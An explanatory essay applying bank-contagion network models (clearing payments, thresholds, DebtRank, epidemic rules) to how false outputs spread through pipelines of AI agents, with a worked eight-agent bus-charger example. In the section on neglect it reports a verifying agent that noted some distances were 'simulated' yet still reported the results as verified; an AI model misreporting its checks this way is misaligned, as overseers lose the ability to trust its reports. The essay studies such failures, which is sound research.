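# Using models of bank contagion to predict how errors spread through networks of AI agents

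## How bank failures spread, and how AI agents pass on false outputs

Financial contagion is the spread of losses from one bank or other financial firm to others. Economists study it with network models, in which each bank is a node, a link joins two banks if trouble at one can hurt the other, and a rule determines when a struggling bank makes its neighbours fail. Errors can spread in a similar way between AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps, often with tools such as web search, and sends its output to other agents or into the world. In a pipeline, some agents work from the outputs of others, so one false output (a claim, figure or piece of work that is wrong by the task's own standard) can end up in the work of many agents.

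Given this resemblance, economists' existing models of bank contagion might be used to predict how errors spread among agents, with agents in place of banks and false outputs in place of unpaid loans. Researchers have begun to try this. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), a monograph on agents as a source of financial risk, applies a contagion threshold to the graph of which agents depend on which. Whether this approach works depends on how losses spread between banks and how false outputs spread between agents.

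### What happens when a bank makes a loss

A balance sheet lists what a bank owns and where the money for it came from. Here is one for Bank A, a small invented bank.

| What Bank A owns (assets) | | Where the money came from | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to households and firms | 60 | Deposits | 80 |
| Loan to Bank B | 10 | Debt to Bank D | 14 |
| Bonds | 30 | Capital | 6 |
| Total | 100 | Total | 100 |

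Capital is what remains when a bank's debts are subtracted from its assets, and it belongs to the shareholders. *Bank capital and liquidity*, a Bank of England primer (Farag, Harland and Nixon, 2013), explains that capital is a source of funding, although people often talk as if it were money kept in a vault for bad times. The bank has already put it into loans and bonds, along with the money it borrowed, but never has to pay it back. The two sides of the balance sheet must always match, so when an asset loses value, either debts or capital must fall too. The bank still owes its debts in full, so capital takes the loss.

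Suppose Bank B fails and repays nothing. Bank A's assets fall to 90, against debts of 94. A is now insolvent, because selling everything it owns would still leave its creditors 4 short. Had B repaid half, A would have lost 5 and carried on with capital of 1. Capital is a buffer that absorbs a shock before it reaches the next node.

Default strictly means missing a payment that is due. Even a solvent bank can default if depositors demand their money faster than the bank can turn loans into cash. *Understanding Financial Contagion* (Caccioli, 2025) points out that models of contagion often use insolvency as a stand-in for default.

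Trouble at Bank A can then spread to the banks that lent to it. If depositors have first claim, Bank D gets back 10 of the 14 it lent, and its own capital has to absorb the missing 4. Simpler models assume that D gets nothing. A bank's exposure to another bank is the amount it loses if that bank fails to pay. A chain of banks with large exposures and thin capital can spread a failure far from where it began.

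Losses can also spread by the other route, between banks that have no contract with each other. Suppose Bank C, which has never dealt with A, needs cash quickly and sells a large holding of the same bonds that A owns. The price falls by a tenth, so A's bonds are worth 27 instead of 30, and A loses half of its capital of 6. Economists call this kind of forced, price-lowering selling a fire sale, and they call the shared holding that makes it dangerous a common exposure. Bank A could survive a loss of 5 on a half-repaid loan to B or a loss of 3 on its bonds, but the combined loss of 8 would exceed its capital.

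### Why 2008 produced a field of network models

Both routes were visible in September 2008. AIG, an American insurer, had sold several large banks guarantees on pools of assets that included risky mortgages. As those assets lost value, the banks demanded collateral that AIG could not supply, and the US government paid. Glasserman and Young (2016), in *Contagion in Financial Networks*, regard this as the event of that year closest to a cascade of defaults through a network. Even here the fit is loose, because falling market values brought AIG down before payments on many of the guarantees had come due.

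When the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, its main direct victim was the Reserve Primary Fund, a money-market fund (a place where firms and households park cash for short periods) that held Lehman's debt. Investors then pulled money out of other funds, including some that held no Lehman debt. The Treasury guaranteed the funds' assets before they had to sell in bulk, so a fire sale was threatened but didn't happen. Haldane (2009), a Bank of England director, said in the speech *Rethinking the financial network* that markets believed Lehman to be a party to about $5 trillion of credit default swaps, which are contracts that insure against default, but the net payouts came to about $5 billion. Haldane compared the episode to the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, which infected around 8,000 people but reduced growth in Asian economies by between 1 and 4 percentage points. A model that included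 only loans and losses would have missed most of the effects of Lehman's failure.

The tools that banks and their supervisors used to measure risk mostly treated each institution in isolation. Jean-Claude Trichet, then president of the European Central Bank, said in 2010 that in the crisis "we felt abandoned by conventional tools." According to Glasserman and Young, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury also had incomplete information about whom AIG owed. Research followed quickly. In *Interconnectedness and Systemic Risk*, Yellen (2013) reported that a search found 624 economics publications on "systemic risk" or "interconnectedness" since 2007, twice as many as in the previous 25 years.

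Much of this work is about what Haldane called a knife-edge. Up to a point, links between banks make the system safer, because many lenders each take a small part of a loss. Past that point, the same links make losses spread further. It would be useful to know whether pipelines of agents have a similar threshold, and where it lies.

### One wrong figure, from a note to a report

An agent works from a text called its context, which contains its instructions, the documents and tool results it has fetched, and messages from other agents. One agent's output affects another by entering that context. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore links one agent to another in its networks wherever the first agent's output becomes part of the second's context.

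A city might use a pipeline of eight agents to find out what it would cost to buy a charger for each of its electric buses. The pipeline has a planner, four researchers, an editor, a reviewer and a writer. The planner splits the question among the researchers. One of them misreads a table that lists 2,100 buses, 1,200 of them electric, and notes that the city has 2,100 electric buses. Another correctly finds that a charger costs $50,000. The editor receives both notes, multiplies the numbers and writes $105 million in a summary. The right answer is $60 million. The reviewer repeats the multiplication, gets the same result and approves the summary. The writer puts $105 million in the first line of the final report and leaves out the number of buses to save space.

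The report does not contain the number 2,100, yet its main conclusion depends on it. For this reason, Xie and colleagues count an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output asserts the claim or would no longer hold without it. Receiving the claim, or repeating it only to reject it, does not count. A false output differs from a bad loan in that the recipient can reject it. The editor could have checked the note against the table and discarded the figure, whereas Bank A loses its 10 whatever it thinks of Bank B.

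The example is invented, but the pattern is common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems from where they entered to where they became visible. The median error passed through five recorded hops. Typically, an agent formed a wrong belief and sent it to another agent in a message, and the belief then led to an action.

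### Adoption, coincidence and neglect

Suppose the researcher's note is wrong and the final report is wrong in the same way. This could have happened in three ways, and models of contagion directly describe only one of them.

An agent adopts an error when it takes the error over from an earlier agent. Showing this requires knowing what the later agent would have written without the earlier agent's message. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a question and the evidence needed to answer it, then recorded its answer with and without a message from another agent. Across five receiving models and five sets of questions, the agent could answer correctly without the message in 2,667 cases. The message turned 297 of those answers (11.1%) from right to wrong, and the share reached 32% in the worst combination of model and question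 set. The researchers audited 82 of these reversals and found that 77 repeated the specific wrong answer in the message, a pattern that random confusion would not produce. When they edited messages to reach the opposite conclusion, accuracy rose or fell accordingly in every combination they tried.

It is easy to overcount how often agents adopt a false value, because they also mention each other's errors without accepting them. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) withdraws Rodrigues's initial claim that false values contaminated a team when every agent saw every other agent's output. In a later version of the experiment, three agents planned a trip, and one had instructions that named the wrong city. A judging model flagged any statement that contradicted the facts, and its error score rose from 0.289 to 0.554 when the agents shared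 their outputs. Rodrigues then had three other models re-sort the same outputs, separating values that an agent asserted from values that it attributed to someone else. The rise disappeared (the change was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero). In 49 of 50 outputs, teammates who had seen the wrong city reported it as another source's claim, and in the remaining one the teammate gave the right city. The prompts had told the agents to flag discrepancies, which surely made them more likely to do this, and no human has yet checked the labels. Still, anyone who measures spread by searching for the wrong value risks the same overcount.

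Two agents can make the same error with no contact between them, as when two researchers misread the same confusing table. An outside observer can't tell this apart from one agent adopting the other's error. In Gong and colleagues' data, most of the errors that looked like adoption also occurred without any message. On 92 database questions that the first agent got wrong, the second agent saw the first's message and was wrong on 86. It also failed on 75 of those 86 without the message, so only 11 errors depended on it. Both agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so shared weaknesses are to be expected.

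Different models share weaknesses too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option substantially more often than the one-third expected if they erred at random. Agreement was higher among models from the same developer, models with the same architecture, and more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

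This is closer to a common exposure among banks than to an unpaid loan between them, and cutting the links between agents would not prevent it. It can also make agents more likely to adopt false claims from each other. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes agents that treat agreement among other agents as evidence that a claim is correct, but agreement is poor evidence if those agents were all prone to the same mistake. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) breaks outputs into single claims and follows them from agent to agent. This tracking can show where a false claim reappears, but only a comparison with a run without the message can show whether the message caused it.

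The remaining possibility is neglect, where an error survives because no agent acts on the evidence against it, whether or not another agent adopts the error. A lone researcher's mistake can go straight into a report this way. Wang and colleagues found that in 72% of their failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and that in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In one run, a verifying agent remarked that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified. These percentages cover only failed runs, so they don't measure how often agents catch errors in time, and a language model did the annotation without a human check. Neglect often accompanies adoption, as with the reviewer in the bus example, who checked the multiplication but never opened the table.

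### What it would mean to predict an error's spread

A claim that bank models "predict" errors among agents could be modest or very bold.

The most modest claim is that the model can be used to rank pipeline designs by how many false outputs they let through, even if its numbers are badly off. Xie and colleagues planted an error in two systems in which a central agent directs the others. When the error started at the centre, it reached every agent in both systems. When it started at an outer agent, the infection rate was 9.7% in one system and 15.9% in the other. Their network model also identifies the centre as the most dangerous starting point. Most engineers would have guessed this without a model, so a real test of ranking needs designs whose order is not obvious.

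Locating a tipping point, which Haldane calls a knife-edge, is harder. Caccioli says the central question for banks is when an initial shock grows into a collapse. For agents, Xie and colleagues derive a condition that weighs the chance of passing on an error, and the pattern of links, against the rate at which agents drop errors. A prediction would give the tipping point in advance. Someone could then test it by weakening the checks in a pipeline step by step and seeing whether small errors start to multiply at that point. Even a correct prediction of the tipping point would not show how far an error spreads once it starts to grow.

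The boldest claim is that these models can forecast how far an error will spread. If a researcher agent gets the number of buses wrong, for example, how many of the other seven agents will come to rely on that number, and how likely is it to get into the final report? There has been at least one comparable attempt in banking. Caccioli describes a model of shared assets, set up with the 2007 balance sheets of US commercial banks, that had some power to explain the failures of 2008 to 2011. For AI agents, Xie and colleagues' model closely follows the measured spread in four layouts, but they fitted the chance of passing an error on and the rate of dropping it to the observed spread in each layout separately. In a real forecast, those values would be fixed beforehand, and the results would have to match runs that weren't used to choose them.

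Which of these is enough depends on the decision. An engineer choosing between two layouts only needs them ranked in the right order, while a firm that wants to publish reports no human has read needs to know how far errors reach. Models made for banks may not provide all three, because a bad loan automatically costs the lender money, while a false output does harm only if another agent or a reader relies on it.

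## Drawing the network of who relies on whose output

Predicting how far an error will spread requires knowing who relies on whom. Economists record this for banks in a matrix, a square table with one row and one column per bank. Boss, Elsinger and colleagues built such matrices for Austria's roughly 900 banks at ten dates between 2000 and 2003 in *The Network Topology of the Interbank Market*. They put debtors in the rows, so the cell in row i and column j holds what bank i owes bank j. The diagonal is zero because no bank owes itself money.

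That makes about 800,000 cells to fill. Austrian banks had to break down their reported claims and debts by banking sector, and those in a group with a head institution had to disclose their position with it. Many small banks borrowed only from their head institution, which determined many cells at once. The central bank's loan register added every interbank loan above €360,000. These records gave exact values for about 90% of the cells. For the rest, the researchers knew each bank's total lending and borrowing, and spread the remaining amounts as evenly as the known figures allowed.

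### Reading the links from an agent system's records

For agents, Xie and colleagues use a matrix in which the cell a<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if agent j's output enters agent i's context, and 0 if it doesn't. Errors therefore travel from column to row. In the Austrian matrix, the rows are debtors and the columns are creditors, so losses travel from row to column when a debtor fails. Using a formula from one field in the other requires swapping the rows and columns first, or the formula will spread the damage in the wrong direction.

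Xie and colleagues fill the cells from logs of which messages went where, or of what each agent's context contained. Context logs are better because they also show files and documents that no agent sent as a message. For each output, one lists everything the agent had in its context, identifies which agent wrote each item, and enters a 1 for that pair.

Drawing the network shows links that the name of its layout can leave out. A "chain" of four agents has three links if each agent reads only the output of the one before it, but six if each agent reads all the earlier outputs, as in the LangChain pipeline that Xie and colleagues tested and also classed as a chain.

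Often nobody kept a context log. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the links from ordinary chronological logs of an agent's tool calls. If a later call contains a file name, web address or identifier that an earlier call produced, the system draws a link. If the two share only a value or a search term, it records a possible link and uses a language model to help judge the doubtful cases. The team marked 234 true links by hand in ten logs to check the method, but so far describes the results only as promising. Matching values can also miss a link when the later output doesn't repeat the value it relied on. The final bus report doesn't contain the number 2,100, so a search for that number would find no link to the researcher's note.

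A link in this matrix means that one agent's output could influence another's, whether or not it provides good grounds for it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing agents' behaviour, distinguishes this kind of influence from support. For example, a false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. Many tools for checking citations record only support, so a network drawn from their output would leave out some of the links that matter most for contagion. The survey also found no benchmark that tests the complete chain of records, so there is no standard way to check whether such a network is complete.

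Each link then needs a weight. The simplest choice is to weight all links equally, as Xie and colleagues do, with one pass-on probability β (the chance that an agent adopts a false output after one exposure to it) for the whole network. This is crude, because agents ignore much of what they read. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found substantial redundancy even in layouts that software had designed for the task, with links that did not contribute to the result. Identifying the links that mattered took repeated runs of the system, whereas a bank can read the size of a loan from the contract.

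### What stands in for a loan, for capital and for a price

The correspondence between the two kinds of network is good for nodes and links and gets worse from there.

| In banking | Nearest thing among agents | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Agent | Good |
| Loan, which exposes the lender to the borrower | One agent's output enters another's context | Good, although an agent can read an output without relying on it |
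| Size of the loan | Chance that the reader adopts an error in the output | No clean counterpart: no contract states it, and it varies with the claim |
| Capital | Checking, and the ability to undo work | No clean counterpart: a check may miss an error of any size |
| Default | Adoption of a false output | Partial: the agent keeps working, usually without any sign of trouble, and may later drop the error |
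| Asset price | None | No clean counterpart: a shared document can mislead all its readers, but it has no price that one reader can push down |

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* has a longer table of this kind and also concludes that capital has no equivalent. Capital is money, like the losses it covers, so a dollar of it offsets a dollar of loss wherever the loss arises. A pipeline's protections are not interchangeable. For example, an hour of spare reviewing time can't be converted into the ability to reverse a payment. The monograph adds that some harm, such as a leak of customer data, is irreversible, and no reserve can make up for it. This argument is strongest for agents that act in the world. A wrong number of buses in a draft is easy to correct before the city orders chargers based on it, but harder afterwards.

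The monograph replaces loan size with an agent's "blast radius", meaning how far its actions can reach. This measure helps in deciding which agents need the tightest limits. But it describes a single agent, and following an error from one agent to the next requires a measure of each pair, as loan size is for banks.

### A loss is divided, but a claim is copied

Suppose Bank B owes 10 to each of three banks and can repay only 18 of the 30. The three lenders lose 4 each, or 12 in total. If B had borrowed the same 30 equally from four banks, each would have lost 3. The lenders' combined direct loss is 12 however many of them there are.

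Suppose three agents read the note that wrongly says the city has 2,100 electric buses. Each gets the whole error, and a fourth reader would too, without reducing it for the others. The error may also come back, whereas a lender writes off a bad loan once. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* describes false claims that reappear in later outputs and gain credibility from repetition.

Banking models also divide each lender's exposure among its borrowers. In a well-known model by Gai and Kapadia, which Caccioli reviews, each bank spreads a fixed amount of lending equally, so a bank with ten borrowers loses a tenth of that amount when one fails. An agent with ten sources might similarly rely less on each. Xie and colleagues' experiments with five agents and a harmless codeword hint at this. The pass-on probability that best fitted the data was 0.92 in a chain and 0.37 when every agent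 read every other, though the difference could also come from how they fitted the model. An agent's reliance on its sources also doesn't have to add up to a fixed total. The editor in the bus example multiplies the number of buses from one note by the price of a charger from another, and an error in either carries through in full.

Gaps in the data are also harder to fill without a total. The Austrian estimates for unknown loans worked because each bank's loans had to add up to a figure on its balance sheet, and an agent has no such figure.

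### Debts run in circles, while many pipelines run one way

Banks both lend and borrow. If bank A owes D, D owes B and B owes A, a loss that starts at A can pass through D and B and return to A. A pipeline in which each agent hands its work to the next has no such loop, so an error can only move forward. Xie and colleagues tested six frameworks, and two of them, LangChain and MetaGPT, ran one way like this. In two others, a manager agent sent instructions to workers and read their replies, and in the remaining two, all agents shared one conversation. In any of these four, an agent can receive its own error back from another agent, which may have added arguments for it.

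Whether a network has loops also depends on what its nodes represent. Wu and colleagues draw one node per action, in time order, so their graphs never contain a loop, because an action can't depend on one that hasn't happened yet. When a reviewer returns a draft and an editor revises it, this kind of graph shows a longer sequence of actions, while a graph with agents as nodes shows a loop between the two. Bank models usually use one node per institution, so a comparison with them should use one node per agent and count rounds of work separately.

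### Links that no diagram shows

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler for the C programming language without an orchestrator and without messaging each other. Each agent claimed a task by writing a small file to a shared folder, then merged its code into a common repository. Carlini also told the agents to keep notes on progress, because every new session began with no memory of the earlier ones and had to learn the state of the project from the files. A false statement in those notes could mislead whichever agents started next, even though a diagram of messages would show 16 nodes and no links.

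Larger teams work in a similar way. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that used a shared database to reproduce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Agents can also affect each other through a tool that stores its results, or through a web page that one agent edits and another later retrieves. In all these cases, the link runs from the agent that wrote the item to the agent that reads it. A source that several agents read but none of them writes to can cause them all to make the same error, but it doesn't carry errors between them.

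Links between agents that rely on a shared memory become visible if the memory records which agents use it. *MAP-Graph* (2026) proposes a shared memory that records where each item came from and uses that history to decide which agents may retrieve or act on it. The history doesn't establish whether the item is true.

Bank supervisors have an advantage here, since they can require banks to report their loans, but their view is incomplete too. The Austrian register left out small loans, and *Rethinking Financial Contagion* (2016) notes that data on loans between individual banks are typically confidential and that no comprehensive dataset existed for the European Union. Researchers who fill the gaps by spreading each bank's lending evenly can badly underestimate contagion, because this makes every loan small, so hardly any single failure looks dangerous. *Assessing systemic risk due to fire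 sales spillover* (2015) recounts how Mistrulli compared the real Italian interbank network, in which most pairs of banks had no link, with an estimate that linked every bank to every other, and found that the estimate understated contagion. In simulations, *Systemic Risk, Maximum Entropy and Interbank Contagion* (2017) found that the standard even-spreading method "severely underestimates" the risk.

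With agents, the same shortcut would probably err in the other direction and predict too much spread, because linking all agents that have permission to open a shared folder adds many links without weakening any of them. Logs of what agents opened are a much safer basis for drawing the network than lists of what they were allowed to open.

### Banking theory also started from the wrong map

Economists were modelling contagion before they had seen a real interbank network. Boss and colleagues cite early work by Allen and Gale, who studied a system in which every bank has debts to every other, and by Freixas, Parigi and Rochet, who compared such a system with a circle of banks. Austria's network resembled neither, because most small agricultural banks had a link to the head institution of their federal state and few other links, and the state institutions had a central bank of their own above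 them. On average, a chain of debts between two banks had about 2.6 steps, compared with one in a complete network and 450 in a one-way circle of 900 banks.

Later studies of other countries, which Caccioli summarises, also found a few highly connected hubs and many banks with few links. Their results differ from the Austrian study's on how often two partners of the same bank also deal with each other. Boss and colleagues considered the Austrian figure of 12% low compared with other real networks, while the later studies describe such clustering as high compared with random networks, so part of the difference may come from the different comparisons. Theoretical models didn't immediately change to match the better data. Gai and Kapadia published theirs several years after the Austrian study, and it still used equal-sized banks with randomly placed links.

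Research on agents may be at the same early stage. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) lists four typical structures: layered, centralised, decentralised and a shared pool of messages. In Xie and colleagues' decentralised layout, each of five agents reads the other four, as in a small version of the complete network from early banking theory. Their tests on real frameworks used three or four agents. Results from such layouts may not hold for a team of 1,000 agents that works through a database. Nobody has yet published an equivalent of the Austrian map for agent systems in everyday use.

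### The eight-agent example

The basic, one-way version of the bus pipeline has ten links. The planner feeds four researchers (R1 to R4), all four feed the editor, the editor feeds the reviewer, and the reviewer passes the approved summary to the writer. The pipeline's first steps resemble those of an Anthropic research tool. In Anthropic's description, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison, a lead agent splits up a question and briefs several subagents.

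Two variants each change only one thing. In the return version, the reviewer may send work back to the editor, which adds one link. In the shared-store version, the four researchers put their notes in a common folder and read each other's. Each researcher then has three more sources, which adds twelve links and brings the total to 22.

The matrix below covers all three versions. Each row is a reader and each column is an author. A "1" marks a link in every version, "a" marks a link only in the return version, and "b" marks a link only in the shared-store version.

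| Reader | Planner | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | Editor | Reviewer | Writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R1 | 1 | 0 | b | b | b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R2 | 1 | b | 0 | b | b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R3 | 1 | b | b | 0 | b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R4 | 1 | b | b | b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Editor | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | a | 0 |
| Reviewer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Writer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

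The diagonal is zero, as it is for banks, although agents reread their own earlier work. Xie and colleagues' model accounts for this rereading separately, through the chance that an agent keeps an error from one round to the next. The folder is not a node, because it stores notes without judging them.

Suppose R1 miscounts the buses. In the one-way version, the error can reach the editor, the reviewer and the writer, and it passes through each of them once. In the return version, it can reach the same three agents, but it can also go back and forth between the editor and the reviewer, and loops like this are what allow an error to keep multiplying. In the shared-store version, it can also reach the other three researchers, so the editor may receive four notes that agree on the wrong number. A diagram showing only messages would leave out 12 of this version's 22 links and look the same as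 a diagram of the one-way version.

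## Choosing the rule by which an error passes from one agent to the next

The matrix of links shows where an error in the bus pipeline could go, but not whether an agent that reads the error will adopt it. To predict that, a model needs a rule for what happens to a node when some of its sources fail or are wrong. Economists have mostly used three rules for banks, and epidemiologists use another for diseases. On the same network, an error can spread under one rule and not spread at all under another. Which rule suits agents is partly an empirical question, and in 2026 two teams measured how language models respond as more of their peers accept a claim or share a post.

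### Clearing payments: a lender loses what its borrower can't pay

Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, worked out what each firm in a network ends up paying when some of them can't pay in full. Their conditions come from bankruptcy law. No bank pays more than it has, its shareholders get nothing until it has paid its debts, and a bank that falls short pays every creditor the same fraction of what it owes them. Each bank therefore pays the smaller of what it owes and what it has:

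p<sub>i</sub> = min(L<sub>i</sub>, e<sub>i</sub> + Σ<sub>j</sub> π<sub>ji</sub> p<sub>j</sub>)

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the total that bank i pays, L<sub>i</sub> is the total it owes, e<sub>i</sub> is what it has from outside the network, and π<sub>ji</sub> is the fraction of bank j's debt that j owes to i.

Three new banks, A, B and C, form a chain. A owes B 10 but has only 4. B owes C 10 and has 3 besides whatever A pays. A pays 4, so B has 7 and pays all of it to C. If A had paid in full, B would have had 13 against debts of 10, leaving it with capital of 3. That capital absorbs 3 of the 6 that A failed to pay, so C loses only 3. Along a chain like this, each bank's capital reduces the loss before it reaches the next bank, and the loss stops at the first bank with enough capital to cover what remains.

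If C also owed money to A, A's payment would depend on C's, C's on B's, and B's on A's. Eisenberg and Noe proved that a consistent set of payments always exists, and that under mild conditions there is only one. Their method starts by assuming that every bank pays in full, identifies the banks that still couldn't, recalculates what the others receive, and repeats until no new bank fails. In the example, A fails on the first pass and B on the second. The procedure also measures how exposed each firm is to the rest of the system, as a 1999 draft of the paper points out. If bankruptcy has costs, such as legal fees, there may be several consistent sets of payments. *A Dynamic Default Contagion Model* (2019) selects the one with the highest payments, because it leaves every institution best off.

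This rule fits the bus error badly. The researcher's count of 2,100 is 75% too high, so when the editor multiplies it by the correct price of a charger, the resulting $105 million is also 75% too high. The editor's correct price offsets none of the error, whereas B's own 3 offset half of A's shortfall. A check usually stops all of an error or none of it. A reviewer who catches three errors in ten reduces the average damage by 30%, but the other seven go through at full size.

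An error can also grow as it passes from one agent to the next. If the city will go ahead only if the chargers cost less than $100 million, the wrong figure makes it reject a project it would otherwise have approved. Under the clearing rule, losses shrink as they travel whenever the banks along the way have capital, but we can't assume that errors shrink in the same way as they pass between agents.

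### Thresholds: a node fails when enough of its neighbours have

Duncan Watts, a sociologist, proposed a simpler rule in 2002. As *Local cascades induced global contagion* describes it, each node has a threshold, which is the smallest share of its neighbours that must switch before it switches too. A node with k neighbours is "vulnerable" if its threshold is at most 1/k, because a single neighbour is then enough. *Impact of directionality and correlation on contagion* gives a version for one-way links, which a pipeline needs. In that version, a node with k incoming links switches when

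m / k ≥ r

where m is the number of those sources that have switched and r is the node's threshold.

Gai and Kapadia (2008) derived such a threshold from a bank's balance sheet. They assumed that a bank loses the whole of a loan when the borrower defaults, because in the middle of a crisis nobody knows how much they will recover or when. If the bank has spread its lending equally over its borrowers, it fails when

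share of its borrowers in default > capital / loans to other banks

In their simulations, each bank's loans to other banks make up 20% of its assets and its capital is 4%, so the threshold is one fifth. A single default can make a bank fail only if the bank has fewer than five borrowers. With four borrowers, it loses 5% of its assets, which is more than its capital. With five, it loses 4%, which uses up its capital but no more. A bank with eight borrowers loses 2.5% per default, so it survives one default but not two.

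The bank with eight borrowers shows how this rule differs from models of disease. In most disease models, the chance of catching an infection from one neighbour doesn't depend on whether the other neighbours are healthy, but a bank that has already lost 2.5 on one borrower is much more likely to fail when another defaults. Gai and Kapadia name this as one of two key differences. The other is that additional links dilute a bank's exposure to each borrower, while in most disease models they only create more ways to catch the infection. Their results on how connected a banking system should be depend on this dilution.

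Gai and Kapadia also considered banks that lend more in total when they have more borrowers. Their main results still hold if total lending rises more slowly than the number of borrowers. If it rises faster, every extra link adds to the risk, but they did not consider this plausible for banks. For an agent that multiplies figures from its sources, total exposure grows in proportion to the number of sources, so adding sources does not dilute its exposure to each one.

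A bank's threshold isn't constant either. If the price of its other assets, which make up 80% of the total, falls by 2.5%, the bank loses 2% of its total assets, or half its capital. Its threshold then drops from one fifth to one tenth, so one default can make a bank with as many as nine borrowers fail. But the new threshold can still be calculated from the balance sheet with simple arithmetic.

Some threshold models use the number of neighbours that have switched instead of the share. *Temporal profiles of avalanches on networks* compares the Watts rule, which uses the share, with one by Centola and Macy, in which a node switches once a certain number of neighbours have. Suppose two of an agent's sources make the same false claim. If its threshold is two sources, it adopts the claim whether it has ten sources or a hundred. It doesn't adopt the claim in either case if its threshold is a quarter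 of its sources. The two rules can therefore predict very different cascades in a pipeline where some agents read three notes and others read thirty.

### DebtRank: distress spreads before anyone defaults

Under the clearing rule and the threshold rule, a bank that has lost 99% of its capital does no harm to its lenders as long as it can still pay. *Leveraging the network* (Battiston, Caldarelli and colleagues, 2016) explains that most stress tests that count only defaults find that one bank's default never causes another, because regulators advise banks to keep their largest single exposure well below their capital. But lenders can also lose money on a borrower that hasn't defaulted, because a loan to a weakened bank is worth less. The paper cites the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, which found that about two-thirds of the losses from counterparty risk in the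 2007–08 crisis came from such falls in value and a third from defaults.

DebtRank is a method that includes these losses. If a borrower loses some percentage of its capital, the lender reduces the value of the loan by the same percentage. Caccioli gives a version in which h<sub>i</sub> is the fraction of its capital that bank i has lost:

h<sub>i</sub>(t+1) = min(1, h<sub>i</sub>(1) + Σ<sub>j</sub> Λ<sub>ij</sub> h<sub>j</sub>(t))

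The term h<sub>i</sub>(1) is the loss from the original shock, and Λ<sub>ij</sub> is the amount bank i lent to bank j divided by i's capital. The limit of 1 means a bank can't lose more than its capital.

Suppose now that bank A in the earlier example is healthy, with capital of 10, and then loses 1.5, or 15% of its capital. B reduces the value of its loan of 10 to A by 15%, so it also loses 1.5, which is half of its capital of 3. C therefore halves the value of its loan of 10 to B and loses 5, more than three times A's loss, although no bank has missed a payment. Under the clearing rule, B and C would have lost nothing.

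The original DebtRank let each bank pass on distress only once. Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2015), in *DebtRank*, removed this restriction because it underestimated distress in some networks. They applied their version to the largest listed European banks between 2008 and 2013 and reduced the value of every bank's outside assets by 0.5%. The network amplified the initial losses about threefold in normal periods and sixfold during the crisis. So losses do not always shrink as they pass between banks, and the clearing rule is only one way to model banking. Caccioli also describes a non-linear rule that lies between DebtRank and models that count only defaults. Under that rule, a borrower's small losses barely affect its lenders, but its large losses affect them even before it defaults.

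DebtRank has no obvious counterpart for the decision to adopt a claim. A lender that hears of trouble at a borrower can mark down the loan, but a reader agent usually gets no sign that the author of a note is wrong. The proportional rule is more useful for predicting the size of a numerical error once an agent has adopted it. Suppose the chargers are half of a $120 million project. The inflated charger cost of $105 million is 75% too high, but it makes the project total only 37.5% too high. If instead the editor subtracts the cost of the chargers from a budget of $80 million, a surplus of $20 million becomes a shortfall of $25 million. That error is more than twice the size of the correct answer. In such cases one can calculate the counterpart of Λ from the arithmetic of the task, without experimenting on the agents.

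### An independent chance at each exposure

The simplest epidemic models give every exposure the same chance β of causing an infection, whatever happened at the others. After m exposures, the chance of at least one infection is

1 − (1 − β)<sup>m</sup>

With β = 0.1, an agent's chance of adopting the error is 10% after one exposure, 19% after two and 88% after twenty. There is no threshold, and sources that don't make the false claim have no effect. Xie and colleagues' model of agents takes this approach, using one pass-on probability for the whole network. It also lets agents drop errors, as many epidemic models let patients recover. In the banking models above, a failed bank stays failed, so they can't represent an agent that reads a correction and changes its answer.

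The main attraction of the independent-chance rule is that it needs only one number. Its weakness is that it treats each exposure to an error as independent. An agent that rejects a false claim because it has seen the original table will probably reject the claim from the next source too. But when several agents repeat a claim, their agreement may persuade an agent that would have doubted any one of them.

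### How one model responded to the number of sharers

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, measured a response curve instead of assuming one. They told mistral:7b, a small open model, that it was a social media user trying to maximise engagement. They showed it a post, told it how many of the peers it followed supported the post, for example 2 out of 10, and asked it to answer yes or no to sharing it. They repeated this 200 times for each combination of m supporters and k peers, with 147 values of k between 1 and 155. This took about two million queries for each of four political posts, two about migration, one about defunding the police and one about the right to own a gun.

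The table compares the results for three combinations with the predictions of simple rules. The settings of the rules are only illustrations.

| | 1 of 3 peers | 2 of 10 peers | 20 of 100 peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share threshold of 25% | Adopts | Does not adopt | Does not adopt |
| Number threshold of 2 | Does not adopt | Adopts | Adopts |
| Independent chance, β = 0.1 | 10% | 19% | 88% |
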